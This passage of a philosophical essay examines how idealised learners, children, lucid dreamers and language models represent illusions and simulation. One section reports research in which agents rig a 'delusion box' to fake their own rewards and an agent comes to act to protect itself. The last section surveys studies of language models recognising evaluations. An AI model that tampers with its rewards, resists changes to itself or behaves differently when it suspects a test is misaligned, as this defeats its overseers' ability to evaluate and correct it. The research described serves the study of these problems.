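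Someone who opened up the robot could point to the lines of $C$ that describe the outer computer, but the robot makes no use of them. It uses a program only to predict the next bit, and for that purpose a single number could replace the separate weights of $C$ and $D$. The robot stores a description of its situation, but this seems too little to count as representing two possibilities.

The difference between $C$ and $D$ could affect what the robot did if it wanted there to be water in the desert, whatever its camera showed. It would then have to check each program for water, and might find it in $D$ but not in $C$. However, its designer would need a general method for recognising water in an arbitrary program. People who accept Chalmers's simulation realism would say that a good method finds water in $C$ as well.

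The learner has no such difficulty with an illusion that ends. Consider a program that outputs desert percepts for forty years and then the percepts of someone waking in a laboratory. Besides describing the laboratory, the program has to specify the day of waking, which takes roughly 14 bits because forty years contain about 14,600 days. Its predictions differ from $D$'s, so it is a separate hypothesis on either way of counting. The learner discards it if that day passes without the laboratory percepts, but programs with later dates remain.

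### Sensors that can fail

Engineers often give a robot a model with *hidden states*, which are facts about the world that its sensors report imperfectly. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of water ahead and, independently, a 5 per cent chance that its water sensor is broken. A working sensor is always right, and a broken one always reports water. The sensor now reports water. The probability that there is none is

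$$\frac{0.8\times 0.05}{0.2+0.8\times 0.05}=\frac{0.04}{0.24}=\frac16.$$

The robot's model gives a probability of one in six to a state in which the sensor is broken and there is no water. This is a simple way of representing "my input is wrong". A model defined only over future inputs could predict every later reading just as well without containing such a state.

The same model can express a global illusion if the fault can be permanent and can imitate a whole landscape. One of its states would then be that the sensors have always shown a desert that isn't there. The robot would have a separate state for a real desert, whereas a model of future inputs has only one state for both cases.

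LaValle, Center and colleagues (2023), in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, build a general theory of illusions on models like this. They define perception engineering as one agent altering the environment to change another agent's perceptual experience. The deceived agent can be a person in a virtual-reality headset, a fruit fly or a robot.

In one example, a robot works out its position from radio towers. It knows how strongly each tower transmits and that a signal weakens with the square of the distance. A tower of strength 1 should therefore produce a reading of ¼ at a distance of 2. If somebody secretly doubles the tower's strength, the reading rises to ½ and the robot calculates a distance of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.4. If somebody raises the strength to 4 or more, no distance fits the reading, and the robot's set of possible positions is empty.

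Each distance places the robot somewhere on a circle around that tower. With three towers, the circles meet at a single point, so after even a small change in one tower's strength, no position fits all three distances. The robot can then infer that something is wrong, but not what. It can suspect the towers only if its model allows their strengths to vary. A deceiver who controls all three can avoid discovery by choosing strengths that make the circles meet at a false position, just as Descartes's demon produces errors that agree with each other.

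LaValle and colleagues define an illusion using two models. One is the agent's own model of the world and its sensors, and the other describes the actual world from the outside. A *correspondence relation* matches states in the agent's model to actual states. The agent has an illusion if its internal state is consistent with its own model but doesn't match the actual state of the world. If this happens at every moment in a sequence, they call the sequence an "illusory perceptual experience". An illusory perceptual experience that lasted an agent's entire life would come very close to a global illusion.

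An agent that is deceived under this definition may be unable to represent that it is, because only the person who writes down the outside model needs that model. Whether a perfect simulation is an illusion depends on the correspondence relation. There is no illusion if the relation matches the table in the agent's model with the data structure in the computer, but there is one if it allows only wooden tables. Chalmers and his critics could therefore both use the definition with different relations. LaValle and colleagues leave out interventions inside the agent, such as drugs and brain-machine interfaces, so their theory covers a lifelong headset more clearly than a brain in a vat.

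### An agent outside its own world

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction to an agent that acts, called AIXI. Each of its percepts consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and output percepts. Write $e_{1:t}$ for the percepts up to time $t$ and $a_{1:t}$ for the actions. The weight of a percept sequence, given the actions, is then (up to a constant factor)

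$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{p\,:\,p(a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

AIXI uses these weights to plan the actions with the highest expected total reward.

Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because it treats itself as outside the world it acts on. They compare it to a video game player who watches the screen and presses the buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating her. AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions.

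This limits what AIXI can suspect about its sensors. It can consider a world that contains a camera with a cracked lens, because a program can simulate the camera and output its pictures. But the program's output is AIXI's percept, and nothing in the program describes how that output reaches AIXI or what AIXI runs on. These environments can't include AIXI itself, because its choices are harder to compute than anything in them. So AIXI can suspect that objects in its environment are fake, as the player might suspect a painted wall inside the game, but it can't correctly describe a situation in which its own reasoning happens inside that environment.

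*Naturalized induction* refers to attempts to let a learner treat itself as part of the world it is learning about. A hypothesis in this approach would have to describe a world, pick out the part that is the learner, and explain how events in that world become the learner's percepts. Lifelong simulation would then be an ordinary hypothesis, in which a computer computes the learner, among other things, and stores the learner's percepts as numbers in certain places. The hard part is finding a mathematical theory in which agents can learn such hypotheses and act on them.

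Wyeth and Hutter examine the simplest proposal, which they call *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff's method to the combined sequence of actions and percepts, so the same program has to explain both. They show that it can fail even in a world where each percept just repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts shrinks towards zero. But no computer could generate those sequences, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them. If the agent rescales its predictions so that they add up to 1, it eventually learns any world without randomness, whatever actions it takes.

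Another proposal gives the programs access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what such programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. This makes an AIXI-like agent no harder to compute than its environments, so an environment can contain one. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, although it still assumes an agent with unlimited computing power. They are less convinced by Orseau and Ring's model, in which the agent is only bits in the environment's memory. That model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but it assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

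In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build on reflective oracles. Their agents consider whole "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Such an agent is uncertain about itself, and it treats its own actions as evidence about everything else. Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. The agent can reason that its copy will make the same choice, and so cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for short programs always creates such links between an agent and its environment, because a universe that uses the same code for both has a shorter description than one with separate code for each.

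These agents can represent much more about themselves than AIXI can. But a universe in this theory is still a probability distribution over actions and percepts, and its weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce that distribution. The same sum includes programs in which a computer in an outer world runs the agent and its desert, and programs in which nothing runs them. So making the agent part of the universe doesn't distinguish these programs if the universe consists only of what the agent does and perceives.

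Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) departs further from AIXI. It describes a world partly by which computations take place in it, so an agent can represent hypotheses about where its own computation is running. This brings the agent closer to representing the thought "a computer is running me."

*The World Is Bigger!* takes the outside view to its limit by treating the environment as one large computation that simulates the agent. Every agent in the theory is therefore simulated, but this alone does not make its percepts misleading.

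### Agents that would falsify their own inputs

An agent could also bring a global illusion on itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of ideal agent would do so if they could. They imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and its environment that can replace anything the environment sends. The agent programs the box as part of each action. At first, the box passes everything on unchanged.

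Ring and Orseau consider four agents, all based on AIXI, that differ mainly in what they try to maximise. The reinforcement-learning agent wants reward, which is part of its input, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does this even if it isn't sure that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of $\bar r$ without the box, it will use the box at the latest when the probability that there is one exceeds

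$$\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With an average reward of 0.5, for example, that is two thirds.

The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, but the goal is defined by what the agent observes. The goal's value halves with every step the agent takes to reach it. Suppose the agent would need ten steps to reach the goal in the real environment and one step to have the box display the same observations. It will then choose the box if it assigns a probability of more than $2^{1-10}=1/512$ to the box existing. The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its inputs correctly, so it has the box send monotonous inputs that it can predict perfectly.

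Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and it learns nothing about the environment behind the box from inputs it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims informally, and their argument for this agent assumes an ideal version that already knows its environment. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

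The three agents that use the box need not be confused about what they are doing. The reinforcement-learning agent may understand that its rewards are fake, and it can let its other observations through. So an agent can represent that its inputs are false without having any reason to want true ones. Whether it has a reason depends on its goal, and false inputs can satisfy the goals of these three agents. The same kind of goal would tempt a chair-making AI to accept a lifetime of imaginary chairs.

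Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, since only a change to its own program threatens its perfect rewards. It therefore has to keep observing the real world, if only to protect itself. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are in a more difficult position, because they generally have to replace their other observations too, which could have warned them of danger.

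In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues studied an agent whose goal is to collect true reward, but which sees only a reported reward for each situation, which may be corrupted. They proved that if any combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, no agent can do well in all cases. An agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it collects than it could have. Under that condition, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

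Suppose a robot can spend each of 100 steps in one of two rooms. Its sensor reports a reward of 1 in the left room and 0 in the right. In one possible world the sensor is accurate, and in the other it reports the opposite of the truth. If the robot spends $k$ steps in the left room, its true total is $k$ in the first world and $100-k$ in the second. It can't tell which world it is in, because its inputs are the same in both. If it always goes left, it may lose all 100 points. Its safest choice is to divide its time equally, which loses 50 points in either world.

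The robot in this example can represent the corruption, because its model contains both worlds. It can calculate how much reward it would lose in each, but it has no evidence about which is actual. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do better if it also learns about the rewards in one situation from other situations. For instance, if at most two sources are corrupt and five report on the same room, at least three are accurate, so the robot can trust the majority. This works for a local illusion, but if every source may be corrupt, the robot can't rely on the majority.

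### What a simulated agent could find out

A robot that suspects it is in a simulation can learn very little from its percepts about the computer running the simulation if the simulation is closed, meaning that nothing outside interferes with it once it has started. Any universal computer with enough time and memory can run the same program, so the robot can't tell whether the computer is made of silicon or cogs. It can't measure the computer's speed either. If the operators pause the simulation for a century between two steps, the robot's clocks pause too, and its next percept is the same as it would have been without the pause.

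David Wolpert's *What Computer Science Has to Say About the Simulation Hypothesis* (2024) argues that the computer could even be in the robot's own universe. Wolpert assumes that computers can in principle calculate everything that happens in a universe. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can be written to obtain a complete copy of its own text and use it in its calculations. Wolpert applies this result to universes and proves that a universe could contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer. People in it could be running the simulation that they are in. There would be two identical instances of each person, and Wolpert considers it meaningless to ask which one is really them.

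Wolpert also uses Rice's theorem, which limits what anyone can find out about programs in general. It implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program's output matches the history of a given universe. So even if someone gave the robot a collection of programs, it would have no method guaranteed to recognise its own world among them.

These limits apply to an agent with no outside information. Some AI agents could be much better placed. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* by Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), two agents play a game after watching a simulation of themselves playing it. The simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1 per cent, that the simulator does not start another simulation, so the chain eventually stops. With that figure, there are on average 99 simulated pairs for every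 real one. The agents know all this, so each suspects it is probably simulated.

Such an agent can easily represent the possibility that it is in a simulation. It already has a correct account of the world, the device and the copies, and only wonders which copy it is. Kovarik and colleagues contrast this with the question of whether humans live in a simulation, because discovering that we do would drastically change how we see the world, not just our place in it. An agent can therefore be right to think "I am probably simulated" without being in a global illusion or needing any concept of one.

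### If the next experience is all there is to predict

Algorithmic idealism is Müller's view that each of us is a pattern of data not located in any world. It implies that the machines in the earlier examples lack nothing if they can't distinguish a desert from a perfect simulation of one, even though they seem to. Müller calls an agent's pattern at a given moment its *self state*. His first postulate is that everything there is to say about the agent at that moment, including what to infer about its past and future, depends on its self state. His second is that the chance of any particular next self state is the probability that a universal method of induction, such as Solomonoff's, would assign it given the current one. These chances are meant as laws about what will happen to the agent, not just a guide to what it should expect.

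An agent may find that its experiences continue *as if* it were part of a world with simple laws. But Müller holds that "I am in base-level reality" and "I am in a very accurate simulation of it" are equally meaningless. On this view, the difference in length between $C$ and $D$ would not make them rival accounts of where the robot is. A closed simulation can be described equally well as a world of its own, without mentioning the computer. It makes sense to say that an agent is effectively in a simulation only when information gets in from outside, for example because somebody interferes.

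Müller illustrates this with Charlie, who lives in a closed simulation running on your computer. If you switch the computer off, the figure on your screen disappears. But Charlie's next experience depends only on her self state, and induction from that state still predicts more of the same world, so from her own point of view her life goes on. Programs in which somebody switches off the simulation no longer predict her next experience, so they drop out of the calculation, but they already had very little weight. Müller compares such a simulation to a film, whose characters come to no harm if somebody destroys the copy.

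The theory also changes what evidence for a simulation could look like. A person might fear that the Moon will vanish and that a strange creature will appear in its place and announce that it made everything. Müller argues that this is unlikely to happen to her, however many simulations exist in which it does, because induction from her past wouldn't predict it. Bostrom's argument depends on inferring "I am probably simulated" from "most people like me are simulated", and under the theory that inference fails.

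If Müller is right, an agent limited to percept histories misses no possibility when it treats a permanent, perfect illusion and the real thing as one, because no fact distinguishes them. But Müller starts from the question of what an agent will experience next, while the robot in the desert wants to know whether the water is there. The answer may matter to the robot even if its experiences would be the same either way. Müller would have to reply that the robot's question has no answer beyond its future percepts. Müller also regards the theory as unfinished. The only detailed mathematical version so far doesn't allow agents to forget anything, which Müller calls unrealistic.

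Algorithmic idealism does allow one kind of illusion, which concerns other people. If you place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house, the figure on your screen is astonished. But induction from Charlie's self state just before the rabbit arrived predicts an ordinary day, so that is probably what she experiences, and the figure no longer shows you what is happening to her. Müller admits that it would be terrifying if our friends were like this, because our contact with them would in a sense be an illusion, though the theory predicts that in everyday life they aren't. An agent can represent this possibility by comparing its predictions for the figure it sees with its predictions for the person it takes that figure to be. These can differ, unlike the predictions for a desert and its perfect simulation.

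## Experiments on how people and language models tell real from unreal

A robot's designer chooses what its hypotheses can describe, so anyone who reads the design can check whether one of them amounts to a global illusion. A child's mind has no written design, and although language models have designers, training determines most of what goes on inside them. Researchers therefore have to work out what children and language models represent by studying their answers and the activity that produces those answers.

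These experiments may identify something that works as an illusion predicate, but they can't show whether a global illusion is a coherent idea. Even if every adult could pick out every fake rock, Bouwsma could still argue that nobody can make sense of a fake that perception would never reveal.

### A sponge that looks like a rock

The psychologist John Flavell and his colleagues studied when children grasp that a thing can look different from what it is. *Understanding violations of Gricean maxims in preschoolers and adults* describes one of their tasks, in which an experimenter shows a child a sponge that looks like a rock. The experimenter asks whether it looks like a rock or a sponge, and whether it really is a rock or a sponge. The correct answers differ, so a child who gives the same answer twice always gets one question right. The experimenter therefore needs both answers to judge whether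 the child grasps the difference between appearance and reality.

In a version with milk, the child sees that the milk is white, watches an experimenter pour it into a glass wrapped in a red filter, and then has to say what colour it looks and what colour it really is. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* reports results for 48 children, 16 each aged three, four and five. The children did four tasks of this kind and four about false beliefs, such as predicting where a boy will look for his puppy if he wrongly thinks it is in the bathroom. One three-year-old, seven four-year-olds and twelve five-year-olds did significantly better than chance over all eight tasks. The groups were small, and the combined score doesn't show how well each child did on appearances alone, but the improvement with age is large.

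The psychologist Michael Siegal objected that the questions may confuse young children. People expect speakers to be clear, but the adult asks two nearly identical questions that need different answers. A three-year-old who knows that the sponge only looks like a rock may still fail because she doesn't notice how the questions differ.

Other evidence also suggests that three-year-olds understand more about error than some standard tests show. In an experiment in *Epistemology for Beginners*, the children learned what a puppet said or believed, and heard that she was mistaken. They could work out from this which box was correct, although they got only 22 per cent of standard false-belief tasks right.

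A child who passes the milk task is applying the simplest illusion predicate, which covers anything that appears to be so but isn't. But she saw the milk before it went into the glass, so she could pass even if "really white" meant to her only that the milk looks white on other occasions. These tasks don't test whether she means more than that, because an experimenter would have to ask about something whose true colour nobody could ever see.

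### Seeing and imagining

Adults rarely mistake something they imagine for something they see, although the brain uses much of the same machinery for both. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain this overlap in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* Someone who wonders whether a couch will fit through her front door can imagine turning it. To get the right answer, she needs to know how objects look as they turn, and her perceptual system already contains that knowledge. A second copy of that system, used only for imagining, would be very wasteful. But if one system does both jobs, its activity alone doesn't show whether there is a couch in front of her.

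In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a spot on a wall while secretly projecting pictures of the same objects there. None of them noticed. This experiment is hard to repeat because anyone who suspects that some of the pictures are real starts looking for them. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by recruiting hundreds of people online and showing each of them a real picture at most once.

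Participants watched flickering noise on a screen and imagined stripes tilted to the left or right. They did this ten times, rating how vivid the image was from 1 to 5 each time. On the tenth trial, faint real stripes gradually appeared in the noise, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. The participants then said whether there had been stripes on the screen or they had only imagined them.

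Dijkstra and Fleming compared three accounts of how people make this judgment. Let $X$ be the strength of the signal from the screen, $V$ the strength of a matching mental image, and $T$ a threshold. Leaving out random noise and a scaling factor, the accounts are:

- The brain keeps the two signals apart, so people judge that the stripes are real if $X>T$.
- The brain treats whatever matches the mental image as imagined, so they judge that the stripes are real if $X-V>T$.
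- The brain adds the signals together, so they judge that the stripes are real if $X+V>T$.

For example, suppose the threshold is 2.5, the image has a strength of 2 and the real stripes have a strength of 1. Together they cross the threshold only on the adding account, where the total is 3.

The results fit that account. Among the 272 people in the final sample, 41 per cent of those whose imagined stripes matched the real ones judged the stripes real, compared with 25 per cent of the others. In the matching group, people who judged the stripes real rated their imagery as more vivid than those who did not, averaging 3.12 against 2.16. If the brain treated matching signals as imagined, both differences should have gone the other way.

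Part of the gap between 41 and 25 per cent may come from how Dijkstra and Fleming selected the sample. They excluded anyone who reported stripes with the wrong tilt. This would have removed people who mistook the imagined stripes for real ones when the two tilts differed, but not when they matched. A second experiment avoids this problem because no one was shown any stripes. Dijkstra and Fleming kept recruiting until 40 usable participants had nevertheless reported stripes, which brought the final sample to 339. Those who reported stripes rated their imagery on that trial at 2.8 on average, against 2.29 for the rest. They also rated it higher on the earlier trials, so people with vivid imaginations seem more likely to make this mistake.

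Nadine Dijkstra and other colleagues then looked for the combined signal in the brain, in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). According to Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain may help it distinguish imagination*, 26 people looked for faint stripes, which were there half the time, while imagining matching or different ones. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region that helps to identify objects and faces, predicted whether a person would judge the stripes real, even when there were none. When that activity rose, so did activity in the anterior insula, which is further forward.

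The researchers think the fusiform gyrus produces a "reality signal" and the insula compares it with a threshold. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that they have not yet shown that the signal causes people's judgments about what is real. To show this, they would have to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and see whether things then seem more or less real. The study also used only simple patterns and one sense, whereas in everyday life people can check whether what they see agrees with what they hear and touch.

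Strength is unlikely to be the only cue. David Hume thought that vivid appearances seem real and faint ones imaginary. According to *Imagery* (2026), Thomas Reid found it nonsensical to treat sensation, memory and imagination as degrees of liveliness, and people can vividly imagine impossible objects. Dijkstra similarly points out that you probably won't take an imagined pink elephant for a real one, however vividly you imagine it. Control could be another cue, though an imperfect one. People can usually change what they imagine at will, but images sometimes come to mind uninvited, and people also have some control over what they see because they can direct their attention. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea conclude that neither the richness of an experience nor control over it separates all imagining from all perceiving, so the brain has to weigh several cues.

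Theorists also disagree about whether the brain has a separate signal that marks an experience as real. In a 2026 conference abstract, Dijkstra, Morales, Peters and other colleagues contrast a theory that includes such a signal with one in which vividness is the main cue. A separate signal would be closer to an illusion predicate than vividness would, but it would only have to sort experiences by where they come from, and the person would not need to have any thought about reality in general.

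This mechanism couldn't help anyone detect a global illusion. A brain that has spent its whole life in a vat receives stimulation as strong as ordinary vision, and that stimulation fits everything the brain has learned to expect. The mechanism would classify all of it as real, which would be correct in the sense that the brain isn't imagining it. Dijkstra and Fleming predict that people won't be able to distinguish virtual or imagined signals from reality if the signals are strong enough.

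### Answering questions from inside a dream

One of Perky's participants remarked, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real". This suggests that an experience can seem real to someone who knows that it isn't. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) separates perceptual from cognitive reality monitoring. Its example of a conflict between the two is a *lucid dream*, in which the dreamer's surroundings feel real but she knows that she is dreaming.

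Dreamers rarely suspect that they are asleep, but lucid dreamers do notice, and some can report it while still asleep. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Appel and colleagues, 2021) describes how four laboratories put questions to 36 people during REM sleep, the stage in which most lucid dreams occur. Before going to sleep, the participants practised answering with eye movements or facial muscles, but they didn't know which questions to expect. The eyes still move during REM sleep, when most muscles barely move, and electrodes can record their movements.

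In one session, a 19-year-old American signaled that he knew he was dreaming by moving his eyes from left to right three times, as agreed. An experimenter asked him for 8 minus 6. Within three seconds he answered 2 by moving his eyes from left to right twice, and he gave the same answer when asked again. A French participant with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden REM sleep, answered yes-or-no questions by contracting one facial muscle for "yes" and another for "no".

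Participants signalled a lucid dream in 26 per cent of the 57 sessions. During those dreams, the experimenters tried to communicate 158 times. The dreamers answered correctly 29 times (18.4 per cent) and wrongly in 3.2 per cent of attempts. In 17.7 per cent, the experts who examined the recordings couldn't agree on what the response was. In 60.1 per cent, the dreamer didn't respond. All the correct answers came from six people.

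These rates are low, but guessing is a poor explanation for them, because clear answers were right almost six times as often as they were wrong. The experimenters also made 379 attempts during REM sleep in which the participant neither signalled lucidity nor reported it after waking, and only one produced a correct answer. Three sleep experts checked whether the participants had really been asleep, and all three agreed on REM sleep for 26 of the 29 correct answers. Konkoly and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the brain could be awake while others are in REM sleep.

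A lucid dreamer judges her whole present scene to be unreal, while someone who recognizes a mirage judges only that one patch of road isn't wet. The dreamer doesn't need to find a flaw in each object, because a single explanation, that she is dreaming, covers them all, as Descartes's demon would. Some participants could also think correctly about something outside the dream. They heard the experimenter's words as if from outside it, or through something inside it such as a radio, and understood that these were the questions they had agreed to answer.

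But they could do so because they had been awake. They remembered the laboratory, the instructions and the code for their answers, and they could recall facts about their waking lives. The dream is therefore a local illusion, but the percepts that expose it came before it, unlike with the mirage. Someone whose whole life had been a dream would have no such memories, so experiments on people who went to sleep in a laboratory can't show what she could think.

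Lucidity is also fragile. Konkoly and colleagues note that a person can know she is dreaming and a moment later believe she is awake. If the dream seems much the same throughout, how real it feels can't explain why her judgment changed. What she can recall about her situation probably matters more.

### Whether language models recognise a test

Developers test language models before and after release, often with invented tasks, and researchers have asked whether the models can tell these tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) extended the method and tested 12 models.

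Each model read transcripts of conversations and of longer tasks in which an AI system used tools, for example to write and run code. Of the 746 transcripts, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. The model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation and whether someone had a practical need for the result. Its score for the transcript was the fraction of its answers that pointed to a test.

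The *AUROC* measures a model's accuracy as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen test transcript higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Needham and colleagues had found values of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model used tools.

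These figures partly reflect the style of a transcript, as well as better clues to whether it is a test. Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts produced by each of the six. All the judges tended to rate transcripts from Claude models as more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models. Which model had produced a transcript accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, even though every transcript came from real use.

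The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. On two sets of realistic tasks, one in software and one in various kinds of professional work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the exchange. When asked where the exchange came from, it answered "test" for about nine in ten of the same transcripts. These answers aren't necessarily inconsistent, since a test can consist of practical work. But they mean that a model's answer to one question is a poor guide to what it represents, much as Siegal said about the children and the sponge.

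In this experiment, the model is asked whether a finished transcript comes from a test, which may be easier than wondering about its own situation unprompted. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models would do unprompted, assuming that the question doesn't distort the answers and that the models answer honestly. Nobody has checked the second assumption. The researchers also report unprompted cases. In an early one, Claude 3 Opus was searching a long document for a sentence and wrote that somebody might have put it there as a joke or a test. In up to a third of runs of certain alignment tests by the company Apollo Research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation.

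Other researchers have looked inside the models. As a language model reads text, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called *activations*. Write $\mathbf a$ for one such list. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold:

$$\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf a>c.$$

Researchers choose the weights $\mathbf w$ and the threshold $c$ so that the probe separates known tests from known real use, then try it on new examples. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Jord Nguyen and others used such a probe to recover the distinction from Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues found that the signal varied predictably with model size in four model families.

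A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about whether the model is being tested, but not that the model uses it. The probe might be picking up a style of writing that is common in tests. In some experiments, researchers changed the activations along a direction that carries this information, and the model's behaviour changed too, which is stronger evidence that the model uses it. These models therefore seem to have something that works as a predicate for tests, but its content could be "this is a test" or something narrower, such as "this text resembles a benchmark".

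### How far these judgments reach

A test is an illusion when it presents things that don't exist, such as an invented company with invented emails. An arithmetic question from a benchmark doesn't mislead a model about anything, because 7 times 8 is 56 no matter who asks. The AUROC figures cover both kinds of test, so they measure how well a model can tell the purpose of an exchange, and only sometimes how well it can tell whether what the exchange describes is real.

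People and language models also use different cues. People distinguish seeing from imagining largely by how strong the experience is, but also by how plausible it is and perhaps by how much they can control it. They don't need a concept of reality to do this. The language models in these experiments receive only text, so they rely on its style, its apparent purpose and how closely it resembles tests. They can explicitly judge a whole conversation, and in this respect they are more like a lucid dreamer than like someone looking for faint stripes.

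Like the dreamer, language models also depend on information from outside the scene. The dreamer remembers being awake, while the model has learned from a huge amount of text, some of it about tests and simulations. Putnam's causal constraint may not prevent a model from thinking about tests if the model can borrow the word "test" from the people who wrote that text, much as a brain in a vat might borrow words from a scientist on a loudspeaker.

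Whether a model could be in a global illusion during a test depends on what counts as its percept history. If training counts, even a completely invented conversation is only a local illusion, because the model has much other input that may help expose it. If only the current conversation counts, an invented one could mislead the model from beginning to end. A model that correctly believed this was happening would be representing a global illusion, using concepts it had learned in training, before the conversation began.

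None of these experiments shows a model considering that all its inputs might mislead it. Researchers asked models whether a transcript was a test, which a model can answer correctly without thinking about that possibility. The experiments on people don't show such a thought either, because the children had seen the white milk, the adults had real stripes to compare with imagined ones, and the dreamers had been awake. Many people can think that their whole lives might be an illusion, as Descartes did, but no study here measured that thought or identified what in the brain makes it possible.
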